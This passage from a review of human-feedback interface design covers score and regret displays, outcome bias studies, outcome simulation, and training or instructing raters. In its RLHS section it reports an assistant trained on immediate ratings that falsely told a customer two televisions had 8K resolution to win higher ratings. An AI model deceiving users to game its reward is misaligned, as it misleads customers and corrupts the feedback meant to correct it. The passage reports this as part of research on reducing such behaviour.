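$$J_{\text{learned}} \ge J_{\text{best}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $J$ is the agent's expected total discounted reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The result assumes clips of one move, raters who apply the model without error and an agent that obeys every answer. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, an error of 2 could cost up to 200. This is a worst case in which the agent is in the affected state all the time. By the same proof, an agent that meets the state once, at the outset, loses at most 2.

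In simulations, agents usually did best when the raters' beliefs were closest to this ideal. In a study with people, priming them to think differently about an agent's capabilities had a statistically significant effect on their preferences. Stray impressions of the agent could therefore affect raters' answers when an interface shows only start and end states. The designer can address this by telling raters what to assume. For an algorithm based on regret, raters need to imagine perfect driving after the clip ends, and the designer can tell them so without a reward function. The designer could also show them what actually happened next, though this has its own effects.

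### A trial of the display

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test a display that only marks the start and end states. A trial could use the delivery task, where the true values are known. One group would see plain clips, a second would see the same clips with the start and end cells marked, and a third would see each clip's regret, which measures how much better the agent could have done. Every group would judge the same pairs, and in half of those pairs both clips would start in the same state.

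Fitting the three weights separately for each group would show how the marks affect raters' choices. If the marks correct the neglect of the start state, its rescaled weight should move from about −0.5 towards −1, and conformance to regret should rise mainly on pairs with different starts. Within each group, the researchers could also tell half the raters that the van will drive perfectly after the clip and the other half that it will drive like a beginner. If this information affects choices more when the cells are marked, the marks are making raters rely more on their own forecasts, including wrong ones.

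The trial would have to be larger than most of those so far. If the marks raised the share of choices that match regret from 70% to 75%, each group would need about 150 raters for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they raised it to 80%, each group would need about 35. Both figures assume that each rater makes 50 choices and that the correlation between one rater's choices is 0.1. The researchers would then learn a reward from each group's choices and check how well the van drives with it on the original map and on one where the destination has moved.

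## What does outcome information do to a rater's judgement?

A rater who judges a clip by its end state has to predict what will happen next. An interface can make this unnecessary by showing an outcome summary, such as that the van made its delivery, the robot dropped the cup or the customer returned the purchase. The rater still has to decide how much the result matters. The summary helps when the result gives her information she couldn't get from the clip. When the result was partly luck, the summary can lead her to favour a bad decision or reject a good one.

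What the designer has to do depends on where the result comes from. A summary of events inside the clip, such as "two coins, no delivery", needs a program that detects those events. On the delivery map the program only has to count, but detecting a dropped cup on video takes a classifier, which can be wrong. For a later result, such as whether the van eventually delivered, the designer has to keep the agent running and wait. That takes seconds in a game and perhaps weeks to learn whether a customer liked a purchase. A simulated result avoids the wait, but the designer needs a simulator and has to assume how the agent and any people involved will act after the clip.

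Even a plain list of events can favour one preference model. For clips A and B in the earlier worked example, the summaries would be "no coins, no delivery" and "two coins, no delivery". Clip B looks better, although it has the higher regret because its van drives away from the destination. The score is calculated by weighting these event counts, so showing them probably pushes raters towards partial return. Adding the distance left to the destination would help raters consider progress too.

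### A lottery ticket

Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 50 with probability 0.01. On average a buyer gets back 0.5 and so loses 0.5. The best plan is not to buy, which has a value of 0, so buying has a regret of 0.5 whether the ticket wins or loses.

The change in expected return depends on the result:

$$\Delta(\sigma) = \big(\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_n)\big) - V^*(s_0)$$

If the clip includes the draw, nothing of value remains at the end, so both state values are 0. The change in expected return is then 50 − 1 = 49 for a winning ticket and −1 for a losing one.

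Knox and colleagues give an expression for the gap between the two statistics. For each move, the effect of luck is what the move turned out to be worth minus what it was worth on average:

$$\text{luck}_t = \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big] - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$$

Added up over the clip, luck minus regret equals the change in expected return.

| | Ticket wins | Ticket loses | No ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
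| Luck | 49.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Change in expected return | 49 | −1 | 0 |

Luck averages out to 0 over many lottery tickets, but a rater sees one ticket at a time. If she judges results, she will prefer a winning ticket to no ticket, whereas if she judges decisions, she will tend to prefer no ticket whether the ticket wins or loses. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either. They note that the simpler regret formula, for tasks without chance, suits choices based on results.

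### What the algorithm learns from lucky clips

An interface that shows "won" or "lost" pushes raters towards judging trajectories by their results. This suits an algorithm that assumes raters choose by change in expected return, but one that assumes they choose by regret will misinterpret their choices. A small calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows how.

Suppose raters compare buying a ticket with not buying one, and choose by applying the usual logistic rule to the change in expected return. They almost always choose buying when the ticket wins, and choose it with probability 0.27 when the ticket loses. If 1% of the tickets shown win, they choose buying about 28% of the time overall. The regret model assigns the same regret to winning and losing tickets, so the algorithm has to fit one gap to all these answers. The best fit is a gap of 0.96 in favor of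 not buying, but the true gap is 0.5.

That error is harmless here, because the agent still learns not to buy. But if the prize is 200 instead, a ticket is worth 2 on average and costs 1, so the agent should buy. The raters' answers hardly change, because they already picked nearly every winner and a losing ticket still loses 1. They pick buying 28% of the time, and the agent again learns not to buy.

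How clips are selected can reverse the error. A designer might show equal numbers of winning and losing tickets because wins are rare and interesting. Raters would then choose buying about 63% of the time, and the algorithm would learn that buying is the better decision even when the prize is only 50.

An algorithm that assumes preferences follow change in expected return removes the mismatch. But as with the earlier choice between a gamble and a safe option, these pairs still wouldn't be enough to determine whether to buy, because raters pick a win over nothing whether the prize is 50 or 200. The designer would also need pairs that compare a win with a sure reward of similar size.

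Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting both choices based on partial return and choices based on regret. In their version of the lottery example, the first kind shows that winning is better than losing, and the second shows that buying a ticket is a mistake. Together, the two datasets contain more information than either alone. The algorithm would have to know which rule produced each answer, so the interface would need to reliably get raters to use the intended rule.

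### Results from after the clip

If the clip ends before the draw, the buyer has paid 1 and holds a ticket worth 0.5. The change in expected return is −0.5, which agrees with regret. If the interface also shows the later draw, the rater will probably value the clip at 49 or −1, depending on the result. Neither preference model predicts this, because both evaluate the clip at the moment it ends.

Showing later results causes a similar problem even without luck if the agent makes mistakes after the clip ends. Suppose the van in clip A drives perfectly for three moves, then turns round and hits a sheep. The van in clip B drives away from the destination for three moves but later delivers. A rater who sees both results will probably pick clip B. The algorithm receives only the three moves from each clip, so her answer counts as evidence that driving away from the destination is good.

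The simplest remedy is to give the algorithm everything the rater saw. If the segment includes the crash, the algorithm can attribute her answer to the move that hit the sheep. But a longer segment contains more moves, so a single answer provides less information about each of them.

### How strongly do results sway people?

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by a result that the decision-maker couldn't foresee. The classic evidence comes from five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). The third is the closest to the lottery example. Forty people rated the thinking behind 16 decisions about money, on a scale from −30 to 30. They knew the odds, and were told that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble and that the decision-maker had no further information.

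In one scenario, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. People rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Across the four pairs of winning and losing versions of this kind, the average rating was 9.9 points higher after a win. Individual raters scored the winning version higher in 60% of pairs, the same in 28% and lower in 12%.

The result of the option he turned down also affected people's ratings. When the man took the certain $200, people rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. This is directly relevant to clip comparisons because a rater who sees results for both clips always knows how the alternative turned out.

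Results can outweigh good evidence about the quality of a decision. In the fifth experiment, 111 students in a class on decision-making imagined that another student would pick a deck of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the other student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is poor, than after a red one, so the student who lost had made a better decision than the student who won.

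The outcome of the draws affected how willing the class was to let the student choose for them again. Of the 29 people who read that the student had lost both draws, 12 became less willing and 3 became more willing. Of the 29 who read that the student had won both, 1 became less willing and 13 became more willing. Each person read only one version, so nobody could have guessed the experiment's purpose by comparing the two.

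Outcomes affected people's ratings even when they thought outcomes shouldn't count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the 20 participants in their first experiment, on medical decisions, whether they ought to take the outcome into account. Seven said no, but those seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated part of that first experiment with 692 people from Mechanical Turk. Everyone read about a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. Depending on the version, the man or his physician decided to go ahead, and the operation succeeded or failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision at 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.36 points when the physician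 had decided and 0.86 when the man had.

Unlike the 1988 students, most of these participants thought that the result *should* count, with an average answer of about 4.3 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). They answered after rating the decision, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. Only 44 people said that the result should not count, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). The delivery experiments recruited many of their raters from the same site. A designer who wants such raters to judge a decision without counting its result probably has to say so explicitly, and even then some bias is likely to remain.

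Neither study included a group that judged the decision without knowing the result, so we can't tell whether successes raised the ratings, failures lowered them, or both. Participants also rated decisions one at a time, and the effect could be larger or smaller when people choose between two clips. But the effect had the same direction for medical decisions, gambles and card decks, and we would be surprised if clips of agents were an exception.

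### When the result reveals a hidden fact

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Their experiments removed this reason for considering results by stating all the odds. Raters often have much less information, and a result can then correct a mistaken first impression.

The strongest case for showing results comes from conversations with AI assistants, not from clips of agents. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that advise customers on what to buy. Only the assistant can see each product's features. If customers rate the conversation as soon as it ends, an assistant can earn a high rating by exaggerating, because they haven't yet discovered the exaggeration. One assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed,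 when neither did.

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before choosing between two conversations. After each conversation, a language model simulates the customer's decision and its consequence, such as whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement. The simulator uses the product facts, not the assistant's claims, so the assistant can't improve the simulated result by making a product sound better.

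For the human study, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people on Prolific and divided them among ten shopping scenarios. Half talked to an assistant trained on immediate judgements, and half to one trained on judgements made after a simulated result. Each person had a requirement for the product, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and they could return it. Everyone rated the service again.

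| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of returns | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Liang and colleagues call the last row "regret", which here means only that buyers returned the product.

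The first two rows are the most relevant to interface design. Before people knew the result, they rated the two assistants almost equally, although one was serving them far worse. Once they knew it, the ratings differed by about a point, because they had the information they needed to tell the assistants apart.

However, the study doesn't show that an assistant would learn as well from people who had seen simulated results. A large language model made the judgements used in training, about 10,000 comparisons for each advice task, and people tested the finished assistants. Simulated results improved what an assistant learned from the model's judgements. Separately, real results changed people's ratings.

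### Telling hidden facts from luck

The shopping study and the outcome bias experiments are consistent if we distinguish luck from hidden facts. A television either had 8K resolution or didn't before the assistant gave its advice, and the assistant could look it up. A disappointed buyer who lowers her rating is responding to a false claim. The losing gambler had made no false claim and overlooked nothing, so the result added no information about his decision.

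Real tasks mix the two. Even in the shopping task, some features were missing from the assistant's product list. An assistant that honestly says it doesn't know a product's resolution may get a poor rating if the customer buys it anyway and is disappointed. If this happened often, training on results would teach assistants to discourage every risky purchase, including sensible ones.

Running a software agent's code is an easy way to get a result. A crash usually exposes a fault that was already in the code, so luck plays a small part. But a summary such as "all tests passed" covers only what the tests check, and a rater may rely on it as people relied on the fact-checking assistant's verdicts in the study by Jain and colleagues. Showing what the program did would leave more of the judgement to the rater.

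In tasks with real chance, a simulator has an advantage over waiting for the outcome because it can run the same decision many times. A rater who reads "3 wins in 300 tickets" can weigh the odds herself. But rare events need many runs. If 1% of tickets win, there is an 82% chance that 20 simulated tickets include no win, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of at least one.

Using a single simulated result per comparison brings back the lottery problem. Liang and colleagues' theory averages the benefit over the results that the simulator might produce, and luck cancels in that average. But luck may not cancel when choices between pairs are counted, because a win of 49 or 199 counts as one vote, and so does each small loss.

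### Seeing many behaviours at once

Another way to give raters context is to show them more of what the agent does. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that arranges up to about 200 behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones side by side. The rater selects two groups, watches the videos and says which group is closer to what she wants. Coloured lines mark the comparisons she has already made, and grey lines mark suggested new ones where several copies of the reward model give different predictions.

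The chart leaves out the predicted reward to avoid influencing the rater. It shows no outcome summaries either, although a designer could add them. Seeing many clips might make a single lucky one less persuasive, but only if wins and losses that follow the same decision appear together. The chart groups clips by how their states change over time, so it could place those wins and losses far apart.

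Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used the chart interface to compare the behavior of a simulated hopping robot for 21 minutes, and compared ordinary pairs for another 21 minutes. They produced 87% more preferences with the chart, partly because one choice between groups counts as several preferences. Judged by the task's true reward, 10.8% of the preferences made with the chart were wrong, compared with 12.8% of those made with ordinary pairs. Robots trained on the chart preferences also got more reward on average, but with only ten people the difference could be chance. Participants found the chart more useful but harder to use.

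Kompatscher and colleagues also report a 69% improvement in the trained agents' performance with simulated raters. These raters chose comparisons by looking up each group's true average reward, which assumes that a person exploring the chart could recognise it by eye. The simulation therefore shows how much well-chosen comparisons can improve performance, but not whether people would choose them that well.

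## How do displays compare with training raters or rewording the question?

Designers can also influence choices without showing anything beside the clips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried teaching raters a rule before they judged any clips and, separately, changing only the question. Teaching raters to go by the score changed their choices a lot, even in a task they had not practised. Teaching them regret had a much smaller effect in the practised task and none in a new one. Rewording the question made choices conform somewhat more to partial return but had no clear effect for the other models.

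The table gives noiseless accuracy under the rule that the researchers were encouraging. Each experiment had its own control group.

| Method | Rule encouraged | Raters per group | Control | Intervention | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, same task | Partial return | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | +21.8 |
| Training, same task | Regret | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | +6.6 |
| Training, new task | Partial return | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | +26.3 |
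| Training, new task | Regret | 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | −0.3 |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | +10.4 |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | −1.2 |
| Rewording, task with chance | Change in expected return | 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | +1.6 |
| Rewording, task with chance | Regret | 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | −4.7 |

The raters came from Prolific, lived in the United States and spoke fluent English. Each judged 50 pairs of clips, and both clips in a pair started in the same cell. Every group in an experiment judged the same pairs, and when the researchers excluded someone, a new recruit judged that person's pairs instead.

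### Teaching a rule

The raters taught to follow partial return first drove the van on practice maps with the "score so far" on the screen. The researchers explained how to add up the score, and the raters calculated it for three clips and got feedback. The raters then judged six pairs of clips without guidance. Next, the researchers told them to prefer the clip with the higher score, went through an example, and gave them six more pairs with feedback on each answer. Finally, the researchers warned them against picking a van that "looks like it might achieve a higher score in the future" and gave them another six pairs with feedback.

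The regret group judged the same practice pairs but learned to compare the "biggest possible final score", which is the score plus the value of the end state. They calculated the end value for three clips and the sum for another three. They were warned not to choose a path just because its score so far was higher. The researchers had picked some practice pairs in which the two rules agreed, some in which they disagreed, and some with equal scores.

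The raters then moved on to the delivery map, where they saw no figures and got no feedback. The partial return group answered the question "which path has the highest score so far?", and the regret group answered "which path has the highest biggest possible final score". The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" They had seen the score while driving and knew what it meant, but had not practised a rule.

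The trained groups therefore differed from the control group both in their practice and in their question, which specified the rule to use. The experiment can't separate the effects of practice and wording. Adding up three rewards is easy, so an untrained group might have done nearly as well if the researchers had asked for the higher score.

Both trained groups' choices fit their rule significantly better than the control group's choices did, but the tests treat every choice as independent. With ten raters per group, a few unusual people could make a large difference. If the correlation between one rater's choices were 0.1, as assumed earlier, the gap for partial return would be about three times its standard error, and the gap for regret would be about equal to its standard error. The estimates are probably somewhat more precise than this because the groups judged the same pairs, but the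 regret result could still easily be due to chance.

The exclusions also make the regret result hard to interpret. The researchers discarded nearly half the recruits in the control and partial return groups, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. Working out the best routes may have helped people in the regret group understand the task and pass the survey. If so, some of the effect of training would come from understanding the task better rather than from learning a rule. The control group would also be a more select set of people, and if such people naturally choose more by regret, the comparison understates the effect of training.

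People can follow a rule without agreeing with it. The partial return group agreed with its rule much less often than the regret group did (4.2 against 6.3 out of 7), so some of its choices must have gone against the raters' own view of which clip was better. That is acceptable if the algorithm treats the answers as comparisons of score, but a designer who later reused the data as ordinary preferences would misread them.

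When the algorithm assumed regret, the regret group's choices led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's. When it assumed partial return, the partial return group's choices led to worse rewards than the control group's, probably because too few clips ended early.

### Using the rule in a new task

Marking a practice answer right or wrong requires knowing the true reward, so in real use a designer would have to train raters on a task with a known reward and then show them clips from the task of interest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues imitated this by training new groups on the delivery maps and then moving them to a task set in space.

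In the space task, a ship has to reach Earth, which earns +50. A plain cell takes away 5, an asteroid field 15 and space junk 1, while a gold nugget adds 3. The worst ending takes away 100. The raters learned these rewards after their training and then judged clips without first practising the rule on the new map.

The partial return group matched the score in 86.3% of their choices, compared with 60.0% for the control group. This is the largest gain in any experiment without a display, and it would still be about four standard errors under the same assumption about correlated choices. Training in regret made no difference to accuracy, and the regret group's average loss was slightly worse than the control group's.

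The researchers suspect that learning regret and then a second task tired people out. They asked participants how difficult it was to focus through the whole study, from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). The regret group averaged 2.4, significantly higher than the partial return group's 1.2. But 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale, so tiredness alone doesn't convincingly explain the result. The regret group's lower confidence in working out the statistic, described earlier, fits the result better, because these raters had to find the best route on a map they had only just seen. They were probably willing to follow the rule, since they rated their agreement with it at 6.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the partial return group.

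Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also argue that regret had less room to improve, because the control group's choices fitted regret better than the partial return group's choices fitted partial return. That is true of the average loss, but noiseless accuracy gives the opposite order. It was 72.9% for regret, which leaves plenty of room to improve, and 86.3% for partial return. The narrow range of reward multipliers discussed earlier may explain why the two measures disagree.

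One proposal is to train raters to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation. This seems sensible, since untrained raters already lean towards regret without calculating it. Nobody has tested this training yet on these tasks.

When the algorithm assumed the matching model, both trained groups' choices led to near-optimal behaviour in the space task more often than the control group's did. The regret group's advantage may be due to chance. The partial return group's result is encouraging after the failure on the delivery map, although the reason for the difference is unclear.

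Another small experiment supports the idea that training can carry over. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, had 20 novices rate a robot arm's movements by setting a reward on a slider. Everyone practised rating movements towards a point, but only half saw the ideal reward as a second bar beside their own. They all then rated movements towards a line without guidance.

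In the guided group, the error in the ratings for the line task was 64% lower than before training. The error in the robot's path was 70% lower, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the experiment does not show that training improved the robot's performance. The two tasks were also closely related, because both rewards penalised large movements in the same way. The novices learned to give the lowest possible reward to a large movement that reached the target, since such movements might damage the robot. They were learning the designer's reward, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want raters to keep their own.

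### Changing only the question

Rewording needs no lessons about a rule. In this experiment, all the raters had the same preparation as the control group in the training experiment, and only the question differed:

- Control: "Which path do you prefer?"
- Partial return: "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- Regret: "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The researchers chose the wording by a ranked vote among themselves rather than by testing the options on raters. The options they rejected included "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?" for regret and "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" for partial return. The partial return option states the assumption behind partial return more exactly than the question they chose, so it might have had a stronger effect.

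The partial return question raised accuracy by 10.4 points. This gain is statistically significant if choices are independent, but it is only about 1.3 standard errors under the assumed correlation. The regret question made no measurable difference (p = 0.685 for the loss). Plots of the choices show that the change in state value, which reflects where the van was heading, still influenced raters in all three groups, including those asked about immediate outcomes.

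Asking a rater about good decisions gives her no information about which route is best, and she may already have been judging the decisions. The control group matched regret in 69.9% of choices, so many people seem to judge the driving even when asked only "Which path do you prefer?"

This experiment had even more exclusions than the training one. The researchers excluded 11 of 20 people in the control group, 9 of 18 in the partial return group and 13 of 22 in the regret group. They used nine people in every group because they could not find a tenth who passed the survey for the regret group before the pool of recruits might have changed.

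Although the shifts were small, choices made under either reworded question led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's choices did. This result again used the matching model.

Researchers used instructions to steer raters long before this experiment. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues told contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only events they saw in the clip. For Atari games, they also told contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. This wording leans towards partial return, the model the algorithm assumed. The instructions also listed what counted as good in each task, such as moving right as fast as possible, so contractors were partly applying the researchers' goals. The study did not compare different wordings, so it gives no estimate of how much the instructions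 mattered.

### Rewording in a task with chance

The last experiment added tunnels to the delivery task. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one, chosen at random, with no penalty for the jump. Entering is a good decision far from the destination, because the van will probably come out closer, but a bad decision near it. If a van enters a tunnel near the destination and happens to come out even closer, the clip scores badly on regret because entering was a mistake, but well on change in expected return because the van ended up in a better position.

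The control and regret groups got the same questions as before. For change in expected return, the question was "Which path do you prefer to start with?", meant to draw attention to where the van would be after the clip.

Neither question significantly affected conformance to its intended model. Accuracy under regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2% in the group with the decision-making question, although the average loss improved slightly. The "start with" question significantly improved the fit to regret, which the researchers had not intended. They tested several combinations of questions and models on ten raters per group, so this unexpected result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

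Results for the learned rewards were also mixed. The algorithm found near-optimal driving more often with the "start with" question and a matching model than with the control group's choices. With the decision-making question, it did better than with the control group's choices only on the larger training sets, and the same or worse on smaller ones.

### Can the methods be ranked against a display?

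Raters who saw figures matched the score in 75.3% of choices and regret in 75.8%, while raters trained in the same task reached 75.5% and 75.4%. These similar final accuracies don't show that training works as well as a display, because the two experiments recruited from different sites, asked different questions and used different kinds of pairs, and the researchers told only the trained raters what to compare.

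Comparing gains instead of final levels doesn't rank the methods fairly either, because the control groups started from different levels and the size of the display's effect depends on the adjustment for the mix of clips. A fair ranking would need people from one pool to judge the same pairs under each method.

There is still reason to expect training to replace a score display better than an opportunity-cost display. Raters can learn to add up the score themselves. But an opportunity-cost display gives them the value of the best route, which they may be unable to work out even if they understand the rule. The results in the space task fit this account, since people could apply the score rule to a new map but gained nothing from learning regret.

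The paper's summary of its results is inconsistent in places. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training led to better learned rewards, but in their summary table they mark partial return training in the same task as worse than the control. They also give the regret question a tick for improved accuracy, although accuracy fell. They mark the accuracy gain for partial return in the space task as significant at the 1% level, but report a p-value of 0.049 in the detailed results. Even 0.049 is puzzling, because a 26-point gap between groups with almost 500 choices each should give a far smaller p-value if the choices are independent.

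### Which methods work without a known reward?

Training raters in the same task has the same problem as displays. Raters see no reward information when they choose, but the designer needs the true reward beforehand to calculate the practice scores and mark the answers.

Training on a different task does avoid this problem, because only the practice task needs a known reward. The raters can then apply the rule to their own values. The two raters in the earlier example, who value a coin at 1 and at 3, would no longer give identical answers. Shown a clip with a coin on brick and an equally long clip on plain white road, the first would call it a tie and the second would pick the clip with the coin.

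This independence could be lost if raters carry over the values from practice as well as the rule. That is less likely in the space task, which had different objects, than it would be if raters practised with coins and then answered questions about coins. The experiments also gave raters a complete list of rewards for the new task. Raters ordinarily have no such list, and adding up their own values for smoothness, speed and safety is much harder than adding up −5s and +3s.

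Training also takes time. The researchers set pay at $15 an hour, based on how long people took in a pilot study, and paid $7.50 for the training study and $3.75 for the rewording study, which works out to about half an hour with training and a quarter of an hour without it. The extra time is trivial for a rater who will judge thousands of clips, but it doubles the cost of a rater who judges 50.

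Rewording the question needs no reward function at any stage and takes almost no effort. However, its effect is weak and unpredictable, so a designer would have to test each wording on a task where the reward is known. Asking about immediate outcomes is an easy option for an algorithm that assumes partial return, but little evidence so far supports using the decision-making question with an algorithm that assumes regret.

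Another option that doesn't require a known reward is to show raters how the agent behaves before they start. In the priming study by Dandekar and colleagues, one group watched a simulated car drive safely and overtake, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All three groups then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. After exclusions, the analysis covered 46 people per group and used only answers given with extreme confidence.

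People who saw the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who saw the safe drive (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. To make such a video, the designer only has to run the agent and record it. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour, because hiding its failures could steer raters towards the answers the designer wants.

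Such a video changes what raters expect from the agent instead of teaching them a rule. It could even be counterproductive if the algorithm assumes regret, because raters then have to imagine perfect driving after each clip. If the agent still drives badly, an accurate video will make that harder.
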